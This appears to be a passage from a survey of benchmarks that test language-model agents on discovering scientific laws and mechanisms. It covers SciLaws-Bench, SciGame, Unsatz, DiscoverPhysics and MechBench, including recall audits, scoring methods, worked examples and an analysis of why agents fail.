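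In the Parallel setting, the hidden law was an exponential rise, A + B·e^(k·(t − T0)), and GPT-5.5 could query any date from 1958 to 2026. It began with 20 dates and measured each one three times. For the first date it got 311.71, 315.19 and 312.28 parts per million. After seven rounds of queries it fitted an exponential trend and, for comparison, a quadratic one. It then submitted the quadratic, with x = t − 2000:

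369.40 + 1.880·x + 0.01375·x²

This scored 0.25, for the trend alone. The next table compares it with the exponential 259 + 110·e^(0.0167·x), whose constants are chosen so that the two curves lie close together.

| Year | Submitted quadratic | Exponential | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 314.7 | 313.5 | −1.1 |
| 1980 | 337.3 | 337.8 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | 369.4 | 369.0 | −0.4 |
| 2026 | 427.6 | 428.8 | 1.2 |
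| 2100 | 694.9 | 843.3 | 148.4 |

Within the permitted dates, the two curves are never much more than 1 part per million apart, while GPT-5.5's three readings for a single date spanned 3.5 parts per million. If that spread is typical, it would take roughly a hundred well-placed measurements to distinguish the curves. The budget allowed that many, since the first round alone returned 60. A preference for simplicity would not have helped GPT-5.5 choose between the formulas, because both have three free constants. Its candidates included the right family, but it chose the other one.

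On another problem the same model did the reverse. The task was to find how the refractive index n of 14 crystals depends on the wavelength λ, and the hidden law was

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + D·λ²

GPT-5.5 collected 158 measurements across all 14 crystals and compared several standard formulas. The version without the last term did better than a plain series in powers of 1/λ². GPT-5.5 then added D·λ², which reduced the largest error to about 0.0001, and its submission scored 1. In the Real setting, it instead submitted a series in powers of 1/λ², which scored 0.21 because its error was about 1.6 times that of the best published formula. This test was harder in one respect, since it used the longer wavelengths of three crystals that were not in the table.

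*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy on the crystals can't be compared directly with accuracy on the Keeling curve, because the two settings differ in how the model gets its observations and in how it is scored. The targets also differ, since a model can beat NOAA's formula for the Keeling curve without finding any true law. The results therefore don't show that choosing the data helped with the crystals and hurt with the Keeling curve.

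SciGame, their own benchmark, keeps the law and the scoring fixed and varies whether the model chooses its own data. On altered versions of laws from papers published in 2026, GPT-6 Astra predicted within tolerance in 65.3% of runs when it received eight preset observations. When it chose its own observations, it reached that tolerance within eight queries in only 30.6% of runs. The comparison puts the second condition at a disadvantage, because those runs had no preset limit and a model that planned to make twelve queries counted as a failure at eight. Still, the result suggests that a sensible fixed design can be hard to beat with very few measurements.

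### The recall audit

Before using the scores to study discovery, Huang and colleagues tested which published formulas the models already knew. They gave each model the name of the quantity to predict and a list of the input variables, with units, short descriptions and typical ranges, but no data or text from the paper. They asked the model to write the standard formula as a Python function five times. GPT-4.1 then compared the structure of each answer with that of the best published formula, checking exponents, terms and variables but ignoring fitted constants. The researchers counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers matched.

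All fourteen models recalled 11 of the 118 problems, some models recalled another 61, and none recalled the other 46. The 11 include the law relating the number of earthquakes to their magnitude, the scaling of metabolism with body size, and the "gravity" law of trade between countries. Recall, averaged over models and problems, was lowest in materials science and engineering, at 21.1%, and highest in ecology and hydrology, at 44.5%.

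Huang and colleagues ran the same test on the Feynman equations. Ten OpenAI models recalled 58.8% of those on average, but only 28.3% of the SciLaws-Bench formulas. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of the Feynman equations and 33.9% of the SciLaws-Bench formulas. The SciLaws-Bench formulas are therefore much less familiar than textbook physics, though a strong model can still recall about a third of them.

A model may have seen a formula that it fails to recall in this test. The prompt asks for the most commonly cited form, so a model that knows the target formula could give a different one. Accepting any published formula that fits the data well raised the recall rate by only 0.54 percentage points, which suggests that this was rare. A harder problem is that seeing the data can help a model recall a formula it couldn't name from a list of variables, and the audit would not detect this.

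### The known form and the full law

In the Parallel setting, the models recovered the published form in 92% of runs on problems that all of them recalled and in 61% of runs on problems that none of them recalled. They recovered the full hidden law in 12% to 13% of runs in both groups.

Memory evidently helps models find the published part of the law. Even without it, they reached the published form more often than not, either by working it out from their measurements or by recognising it in them. Completing the law from there was harder, and memory gave no visible advantage. Among runs that had found the published form, about one in seven completed the law on the universally recalled problems, compared with about one in five on the unrecalled ones. This difference may not be due to memory, because the unrecalled problems on which runs found the published form were probably easier.

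Absorbance is the plainest case. The Beer–Lambert law makes the light absorbed by a solution equal to ε·c·l, where c is the concentration, l is the length of the light's path and ε is a constant for each substance. The hidden law adds a second term:

absorbance = ε·c·l + ε_dev·c^p

All fourteen models found the product, but none recovered the full law. Among the nine whose answers Huang and colleagues examined, the weaker models left out the extra term and the stronger ones wrote c² instead of fitting the exponent p.

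In principle the exponent isn't hard to measure. The extra term doesn't depend on l, so an agent that can vary the path length can isolate it. Suppose ε = 1, ε_dev = 0.1 and p = 1.5:

| Concentration | Absorbance at l = 1 | Absorbance at l = 2 | Difference, ε·c | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Raising the concentration fourfold multiplies the extra term by eight, so p = log 8/log 4 = 1.5. A c² term would grow by a factor of 16. With noise, the readings might be off by more than the few tenths the agent is looking for, so it would have to repeat each measurement many times.

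Noise is the main reason for caution about the 12–13%. The simulator limits noise in proportion to how much the whole law varies, but not in proportion to the added term, which may be a small part of the total. If the added term varies by a tenth as much as the law does, its signal is about 0.3 of the largest permitted noise, and detecting it with confidence takes about a hundred measurements. Some of the missed terms may have been nearly undetectable within the budget. Giving a program the hidden form and having it decide only whether each term was present would show how many of the laws were recoverable at all.

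GPT-6 recovered the full law on 42% of the problems, GPT-5.5 on 21%, and GPT-4o-mini on none. Better recall of the published formulas can't explain GPT-6's improvement over GPT-5.5, since GPT-6 recalled 33.9% of them and GPT-5.5 recalled 34.7%. At least two-fifths of the laws can therefore be recovered with the permitted queries, and the low average over fourteen models is due in good part to the weaker ones.

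The audit doesn't establish that the models discovered the added terms rather than remembered them, because Huang and colleagues tested recall of the published formula only. Language models proposed the additions, with instructions to keep them scientifically plausible, and plausible additions have often been used before. Seismologists, for example, routinely include a term for energy absorbed with distance. Optics handbooks give n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + D·λ² for crystals such as beta barium borate, and when GPT-5.5 tried this form, it labelled the extra term as the infrared correction. Asking models to list likely extensions of each formula without data, then checking whether the hidden law is on the list, would be a fairer test of novelty.

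SciGame has stricter marking and lower scores. Zhao and colleagues required an exact match with the hidden expression. GPT-6 Astra met that standard on 16.7% of the altered laws from recent papers when it chose its own queries. Across the benchmark, 48% of its failures were cases where it had not recovered the exact equation. Zhao and colleagues remark that powerful models tend to fit polynomials instead of forming a physical hypothesis, as GPT-5.5 did with the Keeling curve. The strict standard is part of the reason for the low score. On unaltered historical laws, with four observations supplied, GPT-6 Astra's predictions were nearly perfect, but its formula matched exactly in only two-thirds of runs.

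### Beating published formulas on real data

With fixed data, models did better on problems they did not recall. In an earlier round of the audit, all nine models recalled 14 of the problems, and none recalled 56 others. GPT-5.5 beat the best published formula on 21% of the first group and 54% of the second. For gravity at the Earth's surface, it wrote the textbook formula and tied with it. For the efficiency of industrial chillers, which no model recalled, it fitted a new formula and scored 0.81.

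A remembered formula may stop a model from looking further, but the figures fit at least as well with the explanation that formulas become famous when they are hard to improve on. Huang and colleagues themselves describe the references on the unrecalled problems as weaker. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting how AI models perform as they grow, a young field with few settled formulas. Its agent, which evolves the form of a law and its constants together, found laws that extrapolated more accurately than the published ones.

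The Real setting also separates the newest models less well than the Parallel setting does. GPT-6's average structure score was clearly higher than GPT-5.5's, by 14.2 percentage points, but its fit and validity scores were only 1.2 and 1.1 points higher, and both of those gaps are within the uncertainty. Noise in the real data may leave little room to improve on a good published formula.

### Fit against scientific validity

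A formula can predict well and still be scientifically unsound. On a problem about how readily gold captures neutrons at different energies, Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, with a score of 0.73, but its formula has a second peak near 47 electronvolts that isn't in the data. The formula passed two of the five checklist items and failed the check for hidden fitting freedom, so its validity score was zero.

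To see how general this was, Huang and colleagues took pairs of formulas that two models had submitted for the same problem and checked whether the better-fitting formula was also the more valid one. Across 3,616 pairs from nine models, the two measures agreed 54.9% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. When the fit scores were at least 0.4 apart, agreement rose to 69.5%. Many pairs probably tie on validity, and if each tie counts as half an agreement, ties pull the figure towards 50%. The link between fit and validity is weak, but the 54.9% figure may understate it.

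Validity doesn't guarantee fit either. On a problem about the electric charge inside the proton, eight of the fourteen models scored zero for fit, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores. The table held 37 measurements at momentum transfers up to 1.83, and the test covered 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that all had a typical error of about 0.012 on the table. Their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.088 to 1.02, and neither the checklist nor the data in the table could rule out the bad ones.

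Scores for written explanations can also differ from scores for predictions. In SciGame, when GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own queries, its explanations of altered recent laws scored 0.815 out of 1, while its predictions scored 0.060. The model could describe roughly how the inputs affected the output without having a usable formula.

### Choosing among one's own formulas

An agent that fits several formulas must choose which to submit. Huang and colleagues re-ran the agents' fitting code from saved runs on the 66 Real problems that have a single set of constants. They then used the held-out data to score every formula the agents had tried. The agents had tried better formulas than the ones they submitted.

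Next they tested whether a model could do better by choosing among complete attempts. GPT-5.4-mini made 20 attempts at every Real problem and then chose one by knockout, first within groups of five and then among the four winners. It was given the problem, the training data and the formulas, but no test results. As the pool grew from five attempts to 20, the best fit in the pool rose by 4.5 points and the best validity by 5.3, but the chosen formula's scores rose by less than 2 points on each.

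Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the "best" formula is the one that did best on data the model couldn't see. On the proton problem, the training table wasn't enough to identify it. But some of the model's choices also look poor. In 60% of the groups of five, it passed over a formula that was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity and better on one of them. For 12.7% of its final choices, the pool of 20 contained no formula that was better in this sense, compared with 9.6% for a random pick. The model could have avoided some of these mistakes, because validity can be checked without held-out data by trying extreme inputs and looking at the formula's form.

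The experiment used a small model, and GPT-6 may choose better. Still, the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 had similar trouble choosing among formulas for BoxingGym's noisy systems.

### Model judges and medium reasoning

Language models assign the validity and structure scores and decide what counts as recall. To check these judgments, Huang and colleagues had five scientists mark a sample of 135 answers for each kind of judgment. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same structure score as the majority of the scientists in 66.7% of cases and was within one level of it in 98.5%. The scientists disagreed with one another about as much.

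That is good enough for average scores, but less reliable for the share of laws fully recovered, because a one-level disagreement between 0.75 and 1 changes whether a law counts. The sample also came from only nine models, without GPT-6 or the four others that Huang and colleagues added later, so nobody has checked the judge on the answers behind the 42%. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is also one of the fourteen models tested, as is GPT-6 Astra, which judges explanations in SciGame.

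Every model that can reason before answering ran at its provider's medium reasoning setting, with at most 30 turns. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't show how much better the best ones would do with more reasoning. More reasoning might help most with finding the added terms, because a model has to return to a formula that already fits well and look for what it fails to explain.

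## Unsatz: systems whose variables and form are not given

The agents in the experiments so far knew which quantities the hidden law could contain. For altered gravity, an agent had two masses, a distance and a force, and had to find only the formula connecting them. Scientists often know less, because what they see may depend on something they have not measured or thought of. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark of 80 simulated systems in which the agent must also decide how many quantities there are, which are hidden and what kind of equation each one follows. The name plays on "ansatz", the physicists' word for a trial form of a solution.

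GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. When agents failed, they had usually collected enough data to fit the right equations but had written down the wrong ones.

### Two populations and two hidden resources

In one of the ecology systems, the prompt describes a small ecosystem with two recorded populations and a nutrient feed that the agent can adjust. It mentions that resource conditions may affect the dynamics, but does not specify how many resources there are or how they act. The simulation contains two hidden food stores, which the feed refills. Each population grows on one store and depletes the one the other needs, so the populations compete only through their food.

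The agent has 243 units to spend on seven types of experiment:

| Experiment | Price |
|---|---|
| Standard run, 8 units of time | 2 |
| Run from chosen starting populations | 3 |
| Impulse: add to one population at a chosen moment | 6 |
| Clamp: hold one population at a fixed level | 8 |
| Run at a different feed rate | 10 |
| Run from a wider range of starts, up to three times as long | 14 |
| Assay: exact level of one hidden quantity at one moment | 15 |

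A simplified half of the system shows what an impulse can reveal. Call the populations a and b, and let s be the store that b eats and a depletes. Suppose b grows at a rate of s − 1 per head, and the store follows

ds/dt = 1 − (0.5 + a)·s

With a = 0.5, the store settles at 1 and b stays constant. An impulse then raises a to 1, and for simplicity we assume it stays there. The rival hypothesis is that a harms b directly, with the same long-run effect.

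| Time since the impulse | Growth rate of b, direct competition | Growth rate of b, competition through food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

A standard run takes a reading every third of a time unit, often enough to catch the delay. The last column also shows that the list of variables is incomplete. Population a stays at 1 throughout, yet b's growth rate keeps changing, so the two populations can't be the whole state of the system. *Discovering the Hidden Structure of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Boyen, Friedman and Koller, 2013) describes a search method based on this clue. In a complete description, the present state is all one needs to predict the future (the Markov property), and leaving out a hidden variable typically breaks this property. The method looks for such violations and adds hidden variables to explain them.

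In the full system a would not stay at 1, because its food supply changes with b. Clamping a at 1 breaks this loop, so the agent can see how a affects b without b affecting a. Clamping a at several levels also shows the shape of the effect. In the simplified system the store settles at 1/(0.5 + a), which is 1, 0.67 and 0.4 for a = 0.5, 1 and 2, so each equal increase in a lowers the store by less than the one before.

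A long run exposes slow changes. A store that loses 2% of its contents per unit of time falls by 15% during a standard run, which is easy to overlook, and by 38% during the longest run available to an agent.

GPT-6 Astra used 18 runs of six types, including two impulses, four clamps and four of the wider-range runs. It also used seven assays, which took 105 of the 242 units it used in total. An assay for a hidden quantity that doesn't exist returns nothing but still uses 15 units, so an agent can use assays to find out how many hidden quantities there are. GPT-6 Astra established that there were two, fitted models with one and two resources side by side, and submitted one that passed the hidden tests. But in its model both populations deplete both resources, unlike in the simulation.

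### From a hypothesis to a score

The agent writes each hypothesis as a program in a small modelling language. The program lists the quantities, marks the hidden ones, and gives equations for how each quantity changes and how each instrument reads the quantities. The equations can use arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines, threshold switches and functions that level off. A program can have up to 16 unknown constants, including the starting level of each hidden quantity. Ji and colleagues generated the systems in the same language, so the agent can always express the right answer.

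The agent doesn't estimate constants. A shared fitting program does this for every agent, by minimising

training error = average of ((predicted − measured) / scale of that signal)²

over all the runs the agent has bought. It tries six starting points and returns the constants, the total error and the error on each run. Fits are free, and the agent can't run any code of its own.

To set each budget, Ji and colleagues gave a program the true equations and had it search for the set of experiments that used the fewest units but still provided enough data to fit those equations. They multiplied that number of units by a random factor between 2.5 and 4, so the ecology system's budget of 243 units implies a minimum of between 61 and 97. They kept a system only if the true equations passed the hidden tests after being fitted, starting from the true constants, to data that used the whole budget.

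Those tests come in up to three groups. For the ecology system, eight runs start outside the ordinary range or use unfamiliar feed rates, six involve interventions, and three last 80 units of time. The out-of-range starts go up to 7.5, while the agent can start a population at 2.5 at most. The error for each group is the typical gap between prediction and truth, divided by how much the signal varies. The system's error is the largest of the group errors, and a deterministic system counts as solved if that is below 0.1, so a model with group errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.12 fails. For the 16 systems with inherent randomness, the score compares predicted and true distributions instead.

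### Results on 80 systems

Each model investigated every system once, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Changing over time (36) | Spread over space (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) | All (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
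| GLM 5.3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 22 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Conventional and neural baselines, combined | 3 | 1 | 10 | not run | 14 of 64 |

The top two models' lead is well supported, but the other seven models' scores are too close to rank. Qwen's score may understate its ability, because 40 of its 80 investigations ended when it reached its context or output limit.

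On the 64 deterministic systems, GPT solved 39, Claude solved 31, and the baselines combined solved 14. The scoring favoured the baselines in one respect, because a system counted as solved if any of nine methods solved it on any of up to three datasets, one of which was the data GPT had collected. On GPT's data, PySR solved 5 of the 40 systems it ran on, and GPT solved 17 of the same 40. The baselines matched the agents only on systems where nothing changes over time and the task is close to ordinary symbolic regression. Most baselines cannot represent a hidden quantity, but those that can did no better.

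The choice of a 0.1 threshold affects the totals much more than the models' ranking. At 0.05, GPT would have solved 38 systems and Claude 27, and at 0.2, GPT would have solved 59 and Claude 49.

Remembering textbook laws helped the agents little. In most domains, Ji and colleagues discarded generated equations that matched any of 300 named laws, although such matches were rare. For example, their generator for chemical reactions produces the Lotka–Volterra equations, the classic model of predators and prey, about once in 22 million draws. Agents still tried named laws in 449 of 717 investigations, and in 360 they fitted one but ended with a different model. Of the 34 final models that matched a nonlinear named law, two passed. These agents seem to use remembered laws as first guesses and drop them when they fit poorly. GPT-4.1, in contrast, submitted Newton's law even though its own measurements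 of altered gravity contradicted it.

### What a pass means

Because the score depends only on predictions, it gives full credit to a model that behaves like the true one but looks different. Ji and colleagues chose this deliberately, since different formulas can describe the same system. They compared the 230 passing models with the true programs:

- Six had the same terms as the truth.
- 177, including those six, had the right pattern of which quantity affects which.
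- 25 had a different number of hidden quantities.

A pass is therefore weaker evidence about structure than a correct answer on NewtonBench, where the judge rejects a wrong exponent, but stronger evidence than a good fit, because the tests go far beyond the agent's data. GPT's ecology model, for example, predicts populations well for ten times the length of a standard run but is wrong about which species eats whose food. Detecting that error requires direct probes of the mechanism, which the score doesn't include.

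### Missing data or wrong equations

An agent can fail because its experiments were uninformative or because its equations were wrong. To separate these causes, Ji and colleagues fitted the true program, with its constants left free, to the data each agent had collected.

| True program fitted to the agent's data | Failed investigations | Solved investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Passes from random starting constants | 268 (55%) | 140 (61%) |
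| Passes only if the fit starts from the true constants | 180 (37%) | 84 (37%) |
| Data don't settle the constants | 42 (9%) | 6 (3%) |

In more than half of the failures, the agent would have passed with the same data if it had written the right equations. The proportion is nearly the same among the solved investigations, so successful agents did not succeed by collecting much better data. They also did not succeed simply by using more of their budgets, since DeepSeek and Kimi used 90% and GPT used 93%.

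For the systems that GPT had solved, Ji and colleagues also swapped data and equations between agents. GPT's equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when refitted to a failing agent's data, while the failing agent's equations passed in 11 of 197 when refitted to GPT's data.

The swap leaves little doubt that the submitted equations were wrong. It doesn't show that the experiments were good enough to find the right ones, because data can be enough to fit a law whose form is given without ruling out other forms. For example, a mistaken power law also fitted the first four queries to the sum version of altered gravity. Giving a failing agent GPT's data and letting it start again would show how much the choice of form improves with better experiments.

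In the 180 cases in the middle row, an agent that proposed the true program could have received a poor fit because the fitter got stuck, and might then have dropped the right idea. Ji and colleagues refitted 248 of the failing final models with a much larger search, and none passed. Poor fitting therefore doesn't explain the failures of the models agents kept, but it could still have led agents to abandon correct ones.

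In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents buy observations and interventions to find the direct causes of an outcome, with every variable visible. Across 6,727 investigations by 13 models, poor experimental design accounted for 94.4% of the attributed errors in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones. Agents with more money tested more candidate causes, but they never held the others fixed while testing one.

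The two results are compatible because each choice of experiment matters less in Unsatz than in a task where one careless comparison mixes up two causes. In most Unsatz systems, a single run returns a whole time course for every signal, and even randomly chosen experiments let the true program pass on 27 of 40 deterministic systems.

### Recording the hidden quantities

Systems with hidden quantities were much harder. Excluding the network systems, agents succeeded in 71% of attempts at changing or spatial systems when nothing was hidden, 23% when something was hidden, and 12% when two or three quantities were hidden.

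To test whether hiding quantities caused the failures, Ji and colleagues reran 18 systems with every hidden quantity recorded on an extra channel. Four agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8 of 72 before. Ten attempts changed from failure to success and one from success to failure, so seeing the hidden quantities helped. But the same agents succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts at systems that had nothing hidden to begin with.

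Ji and colleagues conclude that most of the gap has other causes, and the mix of systems in the two groups supports this. Their counts imply that 13 of the 15 systems with nothing hidden involve delays or spatial fields, which nearly every agent found easy. The 18 rerun systems include reactions and reservoirs, and the nine agents solved each of these types once in 36 attempts.

Getting the number of hidden quantities right wasn't enough either. In the original versions of the 18 systems, final models with the right number passed in 8 of 69 cases, and the rest passed in 11 of 93.

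In a network of 12 fully visible nodes, GPT and DeepSeek both found all 16 connections and their directions, but they gave different equations for how one node influences another. GPT's influence levels off as tanh(d), where d is the difference between the two nodes, while DeepSeek's is proportional to d.

| Where the nodes start | Largest difference d | tanh(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs, −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
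| Wider-range runs, −0.7 to 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| Hidden tests, up to ±1.2 | 2.4 | 0.98 |

In ordinary runs the two rules differ by at most 5% at the start, but in the hidden tests a proportional rule can make the influence more than twice as strong as it should be. DeepSeek also left out the nonlinear term that restrains each node. DeepSeek's error was 0.97, and GPT's was 0.094.

### Revisions that fit better and predict worse

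On another ecology system, DeepSeek submitted four models. The last had a training error 76% lower than the first on the same eight runs, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. DeepSeek had removed a cubic term that kept the second population, b, from exploding. At the lowest feed rate, the new equation was

db/dt = −0.427·b + 0.441·b²

When b is below 0.97, the first term dominates and the population shrinks, but above 0.97 the second term dominates and the population grows without limit. DeepSeek's runs at that feed rate never reached 0.97, so its data didn't show this unlimited growth. One hidden test used a feed rate with a tipping point of 1.8 and started the population at 7.3.

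In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues examined 48 of these in which both models had used the same data, and in 35 the final model had the lower training error. Agents apparently chose models by how well they fit the training data. This is a form of the selection problem that *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also identifies as a bottleneck. It seldom changed whether an investigation passed, since only seven of the 720 had a passing model and ended with a failing one.

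Agents could check for this. The fitter always uses every run, so an agent can't hold data back, but it can fix the constants at their fitted values, request one new run under harsher conditions and ask for the error on that run. For DeepSeek, a 14-unit run that started b at 2.5 with the feed at its standard setting might have been enough, depending on where the tipping point lay.

### Reusing a mechanism

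Scientists carry mechanisms from one system to another. For example, the same levelling-off law describes enzyme reactions, nutrient uptake by microbes and feeding by predators. Ji and colleagues used sets of three systems to test whether agents could do this too. The first two systems share a mechanism, but it acts on different variables within different equations. The third is a control, identical to the second except that it has a different mechanism in place of the shared one.

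After an agent had investigated the first system, fresh copies of it investigated the related system and the control. Some copies started with nothing, some with the agent's final program for the first system, and some with the true program. The copies given a program received its equations without the fitted constants or the data.

| Starting point | Related system solved | Control solved |
|---|---|---|
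| No program | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| The agent's own program | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| The true program | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

An agent's own program from the first system helped it solve a related one only when the program was correct. In the six studies where the agent had solved the first system, its program led to success on the related one five times, compared with twice for a fresh start. In the other 29 studies, it led to one success. Across all attempts, agents with a correct program solved the related system in 15 of 42 and agents without one in 5 of 64, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

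The control is meant to test whether the benefit comes from the shared mechanism rather than from seeing any worked example. The results fit that explanation, but agents solved the control so rarely from any starting point that a benefit or a harm would have been hard to detect. There were also only four sets of systems, and one set accounted for half of the ten successes with the true program.

### Particle worlds with hidden matter

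*DiscoverPhysics* is the closest earlier benchmark. Its 22 worlds contain particles that move under unfamiliar forces, and the agent has up to 16 rounds to release and track test particles. To pass, it must predict new paths and give a written explanation of the physics that a model judge accepts. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately but passed fewer worlds.

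One world contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones that also attract, like dark matter. The two best models never proposed invisible sources in their ten attempts. Claude made the visible particles attract more strongly, and GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre or prescribed the particles' orbits. In one run, Claude measured an acceleration near the particles that was 6.7 times what its model allowed, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

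In Unsatz, by contrast, agents often established how many quantities were hidden. They are newer models, but they also had a hint that hidden quantities might exist, because the price list offers assays of them. The prompt in *DiscoverPhysics* contains no such hint. Detecting hidden quantities may therefore be the easier step only when the agent has reason to look for them.

The timing of measurements matters in these worlds too. In one of them, the force varies as cos(πt/2), so it vanishes at t = 1 and is fully reversed at t = 2. In one run, Claude measured over long periods and solved this world. In another run, it guessed a constant force from early data and then ran even shorter experiments. At t = 0.1 the force is still at 99% of its initial strength, so those measurements still fit the wrong law.

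### Without code of their own

Unsatz agents can re-read their data and ask for averages and spreads, but they can't run programs, which makes their failures easier to interpret. In *DiscoverPhysics*, where agents write their own simulation code, a model-based review attributed 16 of 50 failures to a right idea with wrong code. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the force in four of five runs but failed because its code mishandled a particle passing straight through the centre. The shared simulator in *UNSATZ* rules out most failures of that kind.

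It adds a smaller risk because agents have to learn an unfamiliar language, in which powers keep the sign of the number, so the square of −2 is −4. DeepSeek tried to write a bell curve with this operator and got a factor of 54.6 instead of 0.018. But mistakes like this can't explain the gap between models. Ji and colleagues found that the two best agents ended one of 160 investigations with a missing or incomplete model, and the two worst ended nine that way.

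The lack of Python probably hurts analysis more. With it, an agent could plot a growth rate against each population, look for patterns in the errors or hold back runs for testing. Such a tool greatly helped GPT-OSS-120B on the fixed tables with invented terms, though not GLM-4.5-Air.

Results from Mandve and Fernando suggest that a model's ability to run code matters less when another program already does the fitting. When GPT-4.1-mini worked freely on NewtonBench's medium laws, it recovered 8.3% of them without Python, half as many as with Python. When a program planned the queries and supplied fits, the model recovered 37.5% without Python, almost as many as with Python. But the samples were small, and a power law needs far less analysis than a system with hidden stores.

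The score of 48 out of 80 therefore measures reasoning with a fixed set of tools, and the same model might do better in a laboratory where it could write its own. No one has yet run these systems with and without that ability. Code would be most likely to help in the 180 failures where the true equations fit the data only when the fitter starts from good constants, since an agent could estimate those constants from the data before calling the fitter.

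## MechBench: recovering the formula but not its mechanism

Unsatz scores only predictions, so GPT-6 Astra could pass one of Unsatz's ecology systems with a model that was wrong about which species eats whose food. MechBench separately scores the formula that relates the measurements and the process that produces them. On its core problems, GPT-6 Astra found 72.5% of the formulas but only 47.5% of the processes.

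Zihan Yu, Jiadong Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced MechBench in *Mechbench: Can AI scientific agents discover mechanisms beyond phenomenal laws?* (2026). Their laboratory also built SRHarness. 机器之心 reported the results in October. An unrelated benchmark, *MechBench* (2026), tests knowledge of parallel mechanisms, machines that move a platform with several linkages at once.

### Laws and mechanisms

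Kepler's law describes how a planet's period depends on its distance from the Sun, but not why. Newton later derived the law from gravity. 机器之心 uses this example to explain MechBench's terms. A law relates measurable quantities. A mechanism describes the internal parts that produce the law and how they interact, so it also determines quantities that the law leaves open.

Other papers use these terms differently. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats a scientific law as a mechanism with exceptionally broad scope. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) counts a mechanism as recovered when the reported law has the right functional form, which is close to what symbolic accuracy measures. By that standard, an agent that found the formula for an enzyme's speed would be counted as recovering the enzyme's mechanism, even if it hadn't worked out how the enzyme works.

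### Two enzymes with the same rate law

Many enzymes convert a substance into a product at the rate

v = Vmax·S / (K + S)

where S is the concentration of the substance, Vmax is the highest possible rate and K is the concentration at which the rate is half of Vmax. The usual explanation is that the enzyme E first binds the substance to form a complex ES. The complex then either releases the substance unchanged or turns it into the product P:

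E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

Binding has the rate constant k1, release has k−1 and conversion has k2. The product appears at the rate k2·ES, but an observer who measures only S and v can't see ES. There are two standard ways to eliminate it.

- The rapid-equilibrium account assumes that binding and release are so much faster than conversion that they balance each other, so k1·E·S = k−1·ES.
- The steady-state account assumes only that the complex forms as fast as it disappears by both routes, so k1·E·S = (k−1 + k2)·ES.

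Either equation can be written as E = (K/S)·ES. The total amount of enzyme, E0, is E + ES, so ES = E0·S/(K + S) and v = k2·E0·S/(K + S). Both accounts lead to the same law with Vmax = k2·E0, but K is k−1/k1 in the first and (k−1 + k2)/k1 in the second.

The next table compares two invented enzymes, each at a concentration of 0.1 micromoles per litre. Concentrations in the table are in micromoles per litre, and times are in seconds unless marked otherwise.

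| | Enzyme A | Enzyme B |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, k1 | 4 | 100 |
| Release, k−1 | 10 | 490 |
| Conversion, k2 | 10 | 10 |
| K in the rate law, (k−1 + k2)/k1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rate at S = 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rate at S = 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dissociation constant, k−1/k1 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Bound molecules that become product | 50% | 2% |
| Time constant for reaching a steady rate at S = 5 | 25 ms | 1 ms |

The two enzymes have identical steady rates at every concentration, so measuring steady rates cannot show which enzyme is in the test tube. The dissociation constant measures how loosely an enzyme holds the substance. The rapid-equilibrium assumption is nearly true of enzyme B, so K is a good estimate of its dissociation constant. Someone who made the same assumption about enzyme A would conclude that it binds half as tightly as it does.

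*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) analyses the same problem for two force laws that agree on a recorded motion. Neither more recordings of that motion nor a larger model helps. If the laws are a distance δ apart, the safest answer is halfway between them. Its squared error is δ²/4 whichever law is true, and no method can guarantee a smaller one. For the enzymes, the safest estimate of the dissociation constant is therefore 3.7, which is wrong by 1.2 in both cases.

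A different kind of experiment can settle the question. A chemist could follow the first few milliseconds of the reaction, or could observe several systems that differ in one constant, as Shetty and Braga-Neto suggest for constants that appear only in combination. Suppose each enzyme has a variant with k2 = 30 and the same binding and release constants, k1 and k−1, as before. K rises to 10 for enzyme A but only to 5.2 for enzyme B. Since K = k−1/k1 + k2/k1, plotting an enzyme's two values of K against k2 gives a line with slope 1/k1 that meets the K axis at the dissociation constant, k−1/k1.

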